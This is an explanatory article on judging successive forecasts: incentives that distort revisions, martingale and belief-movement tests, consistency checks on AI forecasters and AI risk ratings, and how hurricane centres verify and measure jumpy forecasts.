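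A colleague's agreement makes the expert more likely to repeat her first opinion. In this example, the agreement raises her confidence in that opinion to 57% and increases the advantage of repeating it from about 1 point to 5. Repeating it is now honest, but the decision-maker would see the colleague's opinion anyway and never hears about the conflicting evidence.

The paper's solution is to show the expert some of her colleague's agreements and none of the disagreements before she revises. Hearing nothing then suggests the colleague may have disagreed, which makes it easier for her to change her mind. The gain is small: in one illustrative case, about three more correct decisions per thousand than with full disclosure. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, showing her nothing works better than this selective rule. For AI risk, where a missed danger could be far worse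 than a false alarm, it is safer to collect experts' revised opinions before they see each other's.

Because the model allows only two opinions, it can explain stubbornness but not small steps. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives probabilities, that readers' disapproval grows with the square of each change, and that she weighs this disapproval equally with her Brier score. Her best forecast each time is then halfway between her last forecast and her current belief. If her belief jumps from 20% to 80%, she reports 50%, 65%, 72.5%, and then about 76%. To readers, this looks like a steady run of worrying news, although all of it arrived on the first day.

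A forecaster who makes small revisions isn't necessarily protecting her reputation. Her first forecast may have needed little correction, as in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied. Forecasters may also have practical reasons to revise gradually, as when hurricane forecasters smooth changes in a storm's predicted track.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

In 2009, an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. Three years later, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the 2008 financial crisis to show how forecasts get public attention mainly after a disaster. If people judge forecasters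 only then, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The best possible forecaster knows the predictable part. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives their mean squared errors, where lower is better.

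| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does by far the worst overall but the best when only extreme outcomes count, even though he has no extra insight into when they will happen.

The solution is to select cases by what forecasters said instead of by what happened. A grader who looks at every time the extremist forecast a high number will see that most of the outcomes were much lower. If forecasters give probabilities for a range of outcomes, she can also emphasise the extremes with a weighted score. For example, she could give the question "Will losses exceed $10 billion?" more weight than "Will losses exceed $10 million?", as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome.

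Hoga and Lehmann point out that the forecaster's dilemma has the same structure as impatience for reward, because in both cases a forecast counts for more after some outcomes than after others. As with questions that can resolve early, a forecaster does best under the Brier score by multiplying her honest odds of a Yes by the ratio of the weight on Yes to the weight on No. If forecasts get 20 times as much attention after a disaster as they do otherwise, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% does best to report 17%. If they get attention only after a disaster, she does best to report 100%.

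### Two developers with opposite incentives

A developer that rates its own models can expect blame if it misses a danger, but a high rating may delay a product or drive customers away. Suppose it must rate the risk of a serious incident in the next year as "low" or "high", where "high" means a probability above 20%. The table shows the losses for two developers in arbitrary units.

| Rating | Cost if an incident happens | Cost if none happens |
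|---|---|---|
| "Low", either developer | 100 | 0 |
| "High", developer A | 5 | 5 |
| "High", developer B | 50 | 50 |

In this example, an honest developer rates the risk "high" when it believes the probability of an incident is above 20%. Developer A mainly fears blame. Its expected penalty for a "low" rating is 100 times the probability of an incident, and its penalty for a "high" rating is 5, so it prefers "high" whenever the probability is above 5%. Developer B faces the same penalty for "low", but commercial pressure raises its penalty for "high" to 50, so it says "high" only above 50%. A therefore overstates a risk it believes is 10%, and B understates one it believes is 30%. Both would always rate honestly only if the penalty for "high" were exactly 20.

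The distortion can be even larger if they publish probabilities. Suppose A's Brier penalty counts ten times as much after an incident, while B's counts ten times as much when nothing happens. If both believe the chance of an incident is 10%, A does best by reporting 53% and B by reporting 1.1%.

These costs can also change while the evidence stays the same. Suppose a developer has B's costs before it launches a model and A's costs afterwards, when it has signed up customers. If it believes throughout that the risk is 30%, it will say "low" before the launch and "high" after it, and the revision would look like a response to new evidence. A grader should check whether ratings tend to change around launches, funding rounds or new regulations, even without new test results.

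If changing a rating is embarrassing, the developer will also revise too slowly. Suppose it loses 20 by giving a "high" rating, which would otherwise leave it honest, and another 15 whenever it changes its rating. It will then wait until the risk exceeds 35% to move from "low" to "high", and until the risk falls below 5% to move back. Between those levels, it will repeat its last rating. An outside body could reduce the embarrassment by requiring a fresh rating on fixed dates, so that a change no longer looks like an admission of error.

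### When is "we cannot rule it out" a hedge?

A developer can truthfully write "we cannot rule it out" about a risk of 0.001% or a risk of 40%. The phrase is an honest report if the evidence leaves the question open and the developer would have written something else had the tests gone differently. For example, the developer might have said in advance that a model scoring below 20% on some test would be too weak to be dangerous, and the model then scored 35%. The phrase is a hedge if the developer has a much more definite view and chose those words because no outcome could prove them wrong.

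Some grading rules reward hedging. Suppose a developer rates 100 hazards and knows that 80 have a 2% chance of causing an incident and 20 have a 40% chance. An honest developer states these probabilities and issues a warning about the 20. A hedging developer with the same knowledge writes "we cannot rule it out" for all 100. On average, 9.6 of the hazards will cause incidents, so a generous grader could read the phrase as a 9.6% chance for each hazard.

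| Expected result | Honest developer | Hedging developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that followed a warning | 83% | 100% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.023 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.064 | 0.087 |

Ranking the developers by how few incidents they missed puts the hedging developer first. Wilson and Ebert call this measure the probability of detection and list it among those that forecasters can maximise by always saying yes. Calibration doesn't separate the two developers, but the Brier score does, because the hedging developer's phrase doesn't indicate which hazards are dangerous.

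For rare risks, the choice of proper score also matters. Suppose one developer believes a risk is 5% but reports 0.1%, while another believes it is 0.1% but reports 5%. The Brier score gives both the same expected extra penalty for misreporting, 0.0024. The log score gives the first an expected extra penalty of 0.148 and the second 0.046, so the log score is better for a grader who mainly wants to discourage understatement. If the penalty is small compared with the value of a product launch, neither score will change what the developer reports.

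No score can show what a developer really believed. A developer that couldn't tell the 100 hazards apart would use the same phrase for all of them and get the same grades as the hedging developer. To check for hedging, an outside body could ask the people who did the assessment for confidential probabilities and compare them with the published wording. If they privately gave 2% for some hazards and 40% for others, the uniform wording was a hedge. Employees might still distort their answers if they thought their employer could identify them.

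## What can the revisions show before the outcome is known?

A series of revisions can reveal hedging that a single number can't. The forecaster in the last section moves only halfway to her new belief each time. A reader who has watched her do this before can predict her next revision, and so can improve on her current number without knowing anything about the event. Several tests check for this kind of predictability using only the revisions, so a grader can run them years before a question resolves.

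### Why the next revision should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 10% chance and is waiting for a test result. She thinks there is a 25% chance of an alarming result, which would take her to 28%, and a 75% chance of a reassuring one, which would take her to 4%. Her next forecast will on average be

0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%

which is what she says already. This is no coincidence. The event must follow one result or the other, so its probability today is the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. If the average came to 15%, her own beliefs would imply 15% today, and 10% would be a mistake.

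A martingale is a series whose expected next value equals its present value. A rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale if the event she is forecasting stays the same and she keeps using what she has learned. An outside tester can see this in the data only if the forecaster's expectations about the news are also right on average.

Revisions can average zero even when rises and falls aren't equally likely. The forecaster in the example will lower her number three times in four, but each rise is three times as large as each fall.

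In 1987, Nordhaus turned the idea into a check on forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. As Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) explain in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, he called a series weakly efficient if each forecast is unbiased and uses all the information in the earlier ones. Revisions in such a series average zero and don't predict one another. The halfway forecaster fails this check because she follows a rise of 30 points with rises of 15 and then 7.5.

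Regnier extends the idea to probabilities. She calls a forecasting system efficient if nobody who knows only its past forecasts can beat its latest one under a strictly proper score. She proves that in an efficient system the latest forecast makes all earlier ones redundant, and that revisions have no expected direction and are uncorrelated with earlier revisions. Expected scores also improve with each new forecast.

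In one example, two systems each forecast an event twice. The table shows how often the event happened after each pair of forecasts.

| First forecast | Second forecast | Event happened, system 1 | Event happened, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 14% |

Both systems are calibrated at each stage, and both have a Brier score of 0.240 for the first forecast and 0.160 for the second, so no weighted average of those scores can tell them apart. But system 2's first forecast contains information that its second leaves out, and a reader who combined the two forecasts would score 0.149. A tester could find this fault without seeing any outcomes, because after a first forecast of 60%, system 2's second forecast averages 44%, while system 1's averages 60%.

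### A budget for changing one's mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a limit on how much a rational forecaster's probabilities should move in total. They measure belief movement by adding up the squared changes in a series. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a change from p to q, simple algebra gives

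(q − p)² = [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] + (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement, and the square brackets contain the fall in uncertainty. The forecaster knows p before the news arrives, and her revisions average zero, so the last term averages zero too. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the test-result example, both are 0.0108.

The same holds for every later revision, and no uncertainty remains once the question resolves. The total movement a forecaster should expect, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, therefore equals her initial uncertainty. If she starts at 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A ten-point change adds 0.01 to her movement and a one-point change adds 0.0001, so on average she can make nine ten-point changes or 900 one-point changes. If she instead stays at 10% until the end, her movement will be 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one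 time in ten, which also averages 0.09.

Individual series can be far from the average. If a forecaster starts at 10% and moves only in ten-point steps, half of her series will end at 0% after a single change.

Her current forecast also limits how likely she is to reach a higher one. Suppose she is at 10% now and has a chance c of ever reaching 50%. Whenever she reaches 50%, the event has a 50% chance of happening, so its probability today must be at least half of c. That probability is 10%, so c can't exceed 20%. In general, the chance of ever reaching a higher forecast is at most the current forecast divided by the higher one.

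| Starting forecast | Expected total movement | Average number of one-point changes | Highest possible chance of ever reaching 50% | Movement that casts doubt on a single series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 900 | 20% | 1.64 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 2,100 | 60% | 2.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | Already there | 2.69 |

The last column uses Augenblick and Rabin's formulas to give a total that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Starting from 10%, she would need more than 164 ten-point changes to exceed it. The formulas allow for the worst case, and Augenblick and Rabin believe the true threshold from 50% is nearer 1.31, but even so a single series will rarely fail. A series can never fail for moving too little. For example, if a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, a rational forecaster may move towards 100% in tiny daily steps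 that add almost nothing to the total.

Repeated swings are easier to catch. A rational forecaster's estimate has at most a one in three chance of rising from 10% to 30%. It then has at most a seven in nine chance of falling back to 10%, because the probability that the event won't happen has to rise from 70% to 90%. The chance of making this round trip is therefore at most 26% for one trip and less than 2% for three in a row. The tester has to name the pattern in advance, though, since almost any series contains some pattern that was unlikely beforehand.

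With many series, a tester can compare average movement with the average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when the total movement is at least 3. That would take about 33 questions that start at 10% and run to resolution, or 12 that start at 50%. Unresolved questions can be included too, because movement and the fall in uncertainty should match on average over any period.

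### Do real forecasters move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin ran this comparison on 3,408 volunteers from the US intelligence tournament, who forecast 291 events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random errors in reporting would have had to be implausibly large to explain this. The excess was also a stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

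The volunteers' excess movement could come from overreacting to news, but it could also come from overconfident first forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to events that happen 20% of the time and never revises. Her average movement at resolution is 0.18, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.05, so she has nearly four times too much movement without having reacted to any news. This may help explain why Atanasov and colleagues, using data from the same tournament, found that shrinking people's revisions made their final forecasts slightly worse. If most of the excess came from overreaction, shrinking the revisions should have helped.

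Two other sources came closer to the ideal. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates had 7% too little movement. Its algorithm looks up how teams in similar situations fared in the past, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may stop accounting for part of a game's history as the score changes. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had 4.6% too much movement, but only 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

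An average close to the ideal can hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of known reliability about an event with a 50% chance. People overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones. According to the fitted formula, a clue that justified moving to 51% moved them to about 52%, while one that justified 90% moved them only to about 83%. The switch came at around 64%.

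The same pattern appeared in prices for sports bets and for options on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. Prices moved too much when resolution was far off and each day's news revealed little about the outcome. In the last two weeks before an option expired, its price moved about the right amount or too little. If forecasters of AI behave the same way, they will overreact to individual benchmark results and product launches while the outcome is still years away, and underreact to the few pieces of news that should change their minds. This is an extrapolation, since few of the questions in these studies stayed open for years.

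The analysis of Metaculus that linked movement to worse Brier scores also tested for excess movement. The test covered 5,335 questions, many of them unresolved, over the second half of each question's life. The community prediction's average movement was 0.0238, against an average fall in uncertainty of 0.0191, so it moved about 25% more than rational updating would predict. On the 199 questions about AI, it moved about 52% more. The analysis could not reject rational updating, but it tested each question separately and averaged the results, which makes a small, widespread fault hard to detect. It also mixed probabilities with forecasts of quantities. For quantities, the expected amount of movement depends on how uncertain the forecasters were, which a single central number doesn't show. A pooled test of the yes-or-no questions alone would be more informative.

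### Should people feel foreseeable alarm about AI now?

When an impressive new AI model appears, many people, including some who expected it, become much more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some people who work on AI risk argue that this is a mistake, because anyone who can foresee becoming more worried should already be more worried.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that, within two years, AI will be able to do a month of skilled work unaided. She says that if she saw this happen, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Her probability today must then be at least 0.7 × 20% = 14%. If she says 3%, at least one of her three numbers is wrong. The usual explanation for this inconsistency is that distant dangers feel abstract and people react fully only to what they can see. The same arithmetic applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe can't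 consistently think it fairly likely that good news will bring her down to 50%.

One objection is that a rational forecaster can often predict the direction of her next revision. Suppose she sees a 75% chance that very advanced AI will arrive by 2040, and a 12% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, so her overall risk estimate is 9%. She knows in advance that this estimate will probably rise as the arrival becomes more certain. But it can rise by only three points, and a 25% chance of a nine-point fall balances that rise. This explains a drift from 9% to 12%, but not a leap from 9% to 50% on news that she thought likely.

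A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the later, frightened judgement is better. Someone who panics in lifts can predict that she will feel in danger once the doors close, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate of the risk beforehand. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a close view of advanced AI would improve people's judgement or distort it.

People also change their minds by thinking harder, without any news. If someone said 1% last year after a moment's thought and now has good reasons for 15%, she should say 15%. If she moved only to 3% to look consistent, she would be making a second error.

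A grader can't tell from the published numbers whether a jump from 3% to 20% came from evidence or from fear. She could learn more by asking for conditional forecasts, such as "What will you say about the risk if an AI does a month's work unaided by 2028?" A forecaster who answers 4% but says 20% when it happens has to point to other news that explains the difference. The same method would work for developers, who could state before a test how each possible result would change their risk rating.

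### How often should a number move?

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the movement budget to argue that people who follow AI closely should revise their estimates often. Someone who starts at 50% and moves in one-point steps needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that means four or five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice because some news will cause large changes, but still thinks an ideal market price would move by at least a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

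A commenter called Lawrence replied that the budget limits total movement, not the size of each step. For example, 25 steps of ten points would use it up. In his most extreme example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years and gives no warning. A rational forecaster would then lower her number by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and would change it by more than a point only if the catastrophe happened.

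Kwa and Lawrence later agreed in a joint statement that some models imply frequent one-point changes and others don't, and that Lawrence's model, in which no evidence arrives until the end, almost never fits a well-informed forecaster. They also agreed that people should not set out to make more revisions, which seems right. Evidence about AI arrives steadily, so a forecaster who looks at it often will probably make many small changes. But someone who revises four times a year may be saving up her changes, and she stays within the same budget as long as she bases each new number on everything she has learned.

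The budget is more useful for spotting people who revise too much. One reader of the post noticed that their own probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks. A forecaster who starts at 50% can expect to make about 100 changes of that size before the question resolves, or ten a year if that takes a decade. Someone who moved that much every fortnight would use up the budget in about four years. A forecaster who starts at 10% can expect only 36 such changes.

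### Testing AI forecasters for consistency

AI systems are easier to test than people because a tester can ask them many more questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) looks for answers that would let someone make a guaranteed profit by betting against the model. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 55% chance, someone could sell it a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, collect $1.15 in total, and pay out only $1 whatever happens. These checks work before the outcome is known, but they compare answers to related questions rather than successive forecasts of one event.

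He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' opinions shift predictably as they reason. Six language models worked through forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model rated how strongly each step of the reasoning favoured Yes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the equation

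change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

For a rational reasoner, M should be zero. When M is positive, high initial beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, relative to the average change. When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so a model that began at 80% gained about two percentage points more per step than one that began at 30%.

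Random errors in rating the earlier belief can't explain the positive M. They would push M below zero, because a rating that was too high by chance would tend to fall at the next step. M could also be positive if models state their first thoughts too cautiously and become more definite later, which would be a fault in the opening number and not necessarily in the reasoning. But the combinations with M further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. Those with an M of about 0.04 did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

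When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 combinations had an M clearly different from zero. Debate may therefore help, although the estimates for debates were also less precise.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model that answers the same question many times and can see its earlier answers. The model receives no outside information between answers, so its probabilities should not shift systematically. If the property holds, the probabilities converge to a limit, which a user could treat as the model's final belief.

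Both studies concern what a model does with its own output, so they don't show how well AI forecasters respond to months of real news. The models that He and colleagues tested are also far weaker than the systems now matching the best human forecasters. A better test would replay past events, as FutureSim does. Researchers could compare each agent's movement with its fall in uncertainty, then check whether agents whose movement exceeds that fall also score worse.

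### Which faults the tests miss

Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults and counted how often three tests detected the faults. The autocorrelation test checks whether one revision predicts the next, and the drift test checks whether revisions average zero. With a rational forecaster, each test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| Fault | Movement test, 10 series | Movement test, 100 series | Autocorrelation test, 100 series | Drift test, 100 series |
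|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts to news | 13% | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreacts to news | 10% | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives past evidence slightly too little weight | 9% | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives past evidence too much weight | 38% | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 5% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test did best on the first four faults, the ones it suits. It missed the wrong starting point, which the simple drift test found about half the time. With ten series, each test would usually miss each fault, and most AI forecasters have published fewer than ten on fixed questions.

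The drift test can also indicate bias where there is none. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, a rational forecaster will lower her estimate every month until the event happens or the year ends. Twelve falls in a row are then the most likely result and no sign of bias. The series that jump to 100% balance the falls, so the test has to include them. This is impossible for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because every available series comes from a world where the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. A steady decline in those forecasts therefore wouldn't show whether the forecasters are biased.

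The tests also require every forecast to be about the same event. If a forecaster moves from 30% to 50% because she adopted a looser definition of "superhuman AI", the change adds 0.04 to her movement even though she has learned nothing. A developer's ratings of successive models don't form a martingale, because each rating is about a different model.

Even a forecast of the date of one fixed event can drift for good reasons. Suppose an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later each year the milestone doesn't arrive. A chart of the medians would look like a series of corrections to forecasts that were too early. The probability that the milestone arrives before a fixed deadline has no such expected drift, so a tester should convert dates to probabilities where she can.

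If forecasters publish a full set of probabilities for the date, the tester can use a method from Wilkinson and Ferro, who describe it as the first test for a series of this kind. The tester draws a random date from the newer forecast and calculates how much probability the older forecast gave to earlier dates. If the revisions are sound, the result is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%. A forecaster whose central estimate is always right but who exaggerates her uncertainty would pass Nordhaus's check but fail this one, because her figures would cluster around 50%. Wilkinson and Ferro also construct a faulty series that passes when the tester compares neighbouring forecasts but fails when the tester compares the first with the third, so both comparisons are worth making.

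None of these tests detects ignorance. A forecaster who ignores some of the news makes the same revisions as one who never received it, and those revisions can still form a perfect martingale. A developer that never ran the most worrying evaluations could pass for the same reason. Suppose 10% of a group of events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 10% chance and never revises. Another starts at 10% but later moves to 91% for a tenth of the events and 1% for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels. Both pass, but once the events resolve, the first forecaster's final forecasts have a Brier score of 0.09 and the second's have a score of 0.017.

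## How do meteorologists grade forecasts that are reissued every few hours?

Hurricane forecasters can check a series of revisions both for consistency and against outcomes, though the first check can't replace the second. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours. Each one gives the storm's expected position and highest wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. By any given time, the Center may have already forecast the storm's position for that time at eight different lead times.

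### A separate grade for each lead time

After each season, the Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", its own reconstruction of where each storm went. It averages the errors separately for each lead time. It also runs a simple statistical model called CLIPER5, which predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, using no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The Center then calculates

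skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The table gives results for Atlantic storms from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Lead time | Cases in 2025 | Error, 2025 | Baseline error, 2025 | Skill, 2025 | Error, 2020–24 | Skill, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
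| 12 hours | 215 | 20 | 42 | 52% | 23 | 49% |
| 24 hours | 191 | 33 | 89 | 64% | 34 | 64% |
| 48 hours | 148 | 53 | 191 | 72% | 59 | 71% |
| 72 hours | 111 | 85 | 294 | 71% | 90 | 70% |
| 120 hours | 64 | 162 | 439 | 63% | 185 | 57% |

The baseline helps separate better forecasting from easier storms. At 24 hours, the Center's average error was 5% lower than in the previous five years, but the baseline's error was 7% lower, so the storms were probably easier to predict. At 120 hours, the Center's error fell by 13% while the baseline's rose by 3%, which looks more like real improvement.

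Forecasts of wind speed show the opposite pattern. At 120 hours, the average error rose from 13.6 knots in 2020–24 to 20.4 knots in 2025. But many storms strengthened unusually fast in 2025, and the baseline's error rose even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the Center's skill rose from 32% to 46%.

Some critics argue that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of difficulty and that the Center should compare its forecasters with an average of several weather models. In an unpublished study of 1990–2009, the Center found that CLIPER5's yearly error explained 67% of the variation in the Center's yearly error at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that CLIPER5 is adequate for a whole season but less useful for a single storm. The low figure at 120 hours is also a reason to be cautious about the apparent improvement there.

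Several rules keep the comparison fair. If a storm changes suddenly and the Center issues a special advisory between its regular forecasts, it still grades the original forecast. It runs the baseline on the data forecasters had at the time, because corrected data would make the baseline look much better than it could have been. When it compares itself with weather models, it includes only cases that all of them forecast. In 2025, the first season in which the Center used AI weather models in real time, Google DeepMind's model had an average error of 41 nautical miles at 48 hours in these cases, against 49 for the Center. At 120 hours the Center was slightly ahead, with an average error of 169 nautical miles against the model's 173.

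A less satisfactory rule is that the Center grades a forecast only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone at the forecast time. If forecasters predict a storm's position five days ahead and the storm dies after three, the average excludes that prediction. This is partly why the table has 215 cases at 12 hours and only 64 at 120. The rows therefore cover different mixes of storms, and the 120-hour row includes only those that lasted.

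A long record of forecast errors is more informative than any one season. Atlantic track errors at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, and errors at 96 and 120 hours by 60–70%. Forecasts in 2024 set accuracy records at every lead time, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*. Anyone can check such claims, because the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page includes the individual errors of Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. The Center also reports missed targets, as in 2025, when its average 48-hour track error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52.

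### Grading the wind probabilities

The National Hurricane Center published its first hurricane probabilities in August 1983, for Hurricane Alicia. As *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model* explains, these covered only where the storm's centre might pass. The current system estimates the chance that winds at each place will exceed 34, 50 or 64 knots. It starts with the official forecast and creates 1,000 alternative versions of the storm by adding errors like those in past forecasts. If 300 of them bring winds above 34 knots to a town, the town's probability of such winds is 30%.

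In *A New Method for Estimating Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities*, DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues (2009) used the 2006 and 2007 seasons to test the system's calibration and calculate its Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to a baseline's. Their baseline was the official forecast converted to probabilities of 100% for places inside the predicted winds and 0% for all others. The system's probabilities were well calibrated and scored better than this baseline.

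Skill scores can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe, which matters for rare events. Regnier notes that meteorologists often use skill scores with this flaw, known as improper scores, because they value the adjustment for difficulty more than they fear dishonest forecasts. Suppose the baseline forecast is always 10%, and the grader calculates a separate skill score for each question. The baseline's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes a forecaster's errors count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.14%. The grader can largely avoid this by averaging the scores over many cases before dividing, or avoid it completely by subtracting the baseline's score instead.

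A high skill score also doesn't show that each new probability fully reflects what forecasters already knew. In *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* (2018), Regnier found evidence that both the Center's wind probabilities and statistical election forecasts could be improved by making better use of the predictors they already included. One possible cause in the hurricane forecasts is that the 1,000 simulated storms are built around the official track, so if forecasters are slow to move that track, the probabilities will be slow to change too.

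Tests that use only the revisions are particularly helpful here because the outcome is sometimes unknown. The strongest wind in an area may miss every working instrument. But the tester has to include places that the storm missed. New York's probabilities rose every day before Hurricane Sandy arrived, and someone who studied only cities that were hit would wrongly conclude that forecasters always react too slowly. The tester also can't treat every probability as separate evidence, because a single storm produces probabilities for many places and periods, and a shift in its track changes most of them together.

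If the tests find a fault, the Center could correct it fairly simply by calculating how often strong winds followed each combination of earlier and later probabilities, and publishing that frequency instead of the latest probability.

### How to measure a flip-flop

Meteorologists call a series of forecasts jumpy if it changes a lot from one issue to the next, especially back and forth. The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) illustrates three patterns with temperature forecasts for one place and time. The table adds two measures of jumpiness.

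| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Sum of changes | Flip-flop index | Divergence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 17 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The flip-flop index comes from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018), in *Flip-Flop Index*, introduced it. For a series of n forecasts, it is

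flip-flop index = (sum of absolute changes − gap between highest and lowest forecast) ÷ (n − 2)

In the last row, the changes are 4, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 17. The highest and lowest forecasts are 6 degrees apart, so the index is (17 − 6) ÷ 3 = 3.7. A steady trend always scores zero because its changes add up to the gap between its highest and lowest values.

*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains the index in terms of people who change their plans. Suppose a family will have a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and visit a museum otherwise. If successive forecasts are 30%, 60% and 35%, they switch to the museum and then back to the picnic. The index for this series is 25 percentage points, because anyone whose threshold is between 35% and 60% changes plans twice.

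The divergence index, developed by ECMWF researchers, subtracts the gap between the first and last forecasts instead, and divides by n − 1. Its main advantage is that it also works for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that a weather centre makes by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) describes earlier work in which Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson measured jumps in the ensemble's average and in its single main run. The average was steadier, but their method ignored changes in how widely the forecasts were spread.

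The newer method measures the change between two ensembles as the average distance between a forecast in one and a forecast in the other, minus half the average distance between forecasts within each (counting each forecast's zero distance to itself). Suppose an old ensemble has two tracks, one passing over a town and one 100 km east of it. If the new tracks pass 100 km and 200 km east, the change is 100 − 25 − 25 = 50 km. If both new tracks pass 50 km east, the average position stays the same, but the change is 50 − 25 − 0 = 25 km because the forecast has become more certain.

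Neither index shows whether a forecaster is revising well. A forecaster who responds to a piece of news by moving her forecast only halfway to her new belief at each revision gets a perfect flip-flop score of zero, although her revisions are predictable and fail the martingale test. An efficient forecaster will sometimes reverse direction because the news does, so someone whose pay depended on a low flip-flop index would have good reason to hold back information.

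### Does a jumpy forecast deserve less trust?

In *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) found no link between how much a forecast jumps from one issue to the next and how accurate it is, although many people would trust a forecast less if it had just changed twice. They studied ensembles from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, using 139 cases from the 2019–21 hurricane seasons, each with at least six successive forecasts for the same time. They advise people to judge confidence by how widely the forecasts in an ensemble are spread.

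Hurricane Laura in 2020 was one of the jumpy cases. Between 22 and 24 August, successive ECMWF ensembles alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely place for landfall. The storm reached Louisiana on the 27th. The other two centres' forecasts for Laura didn't jump in the same way, and the jumpiest cases generally differed between centres. This suggests that jumpiness doesn't mainly reflect how unpredictable a storm is, because then all three systems' forecasts should have been jumpy for the same storms.

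Successive forecasts can also agree closely with one another and all be wrong, as when a model always puts storms too far east. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial from the scores software package, constructs two sets of artificial forecasts with identical errors at every lead time, so a test of accuracy alone couldn't tell them apart. The index is above 1 in 19% of the series in the first set and in 85% in the second, where the errors alternate between too high and too low.

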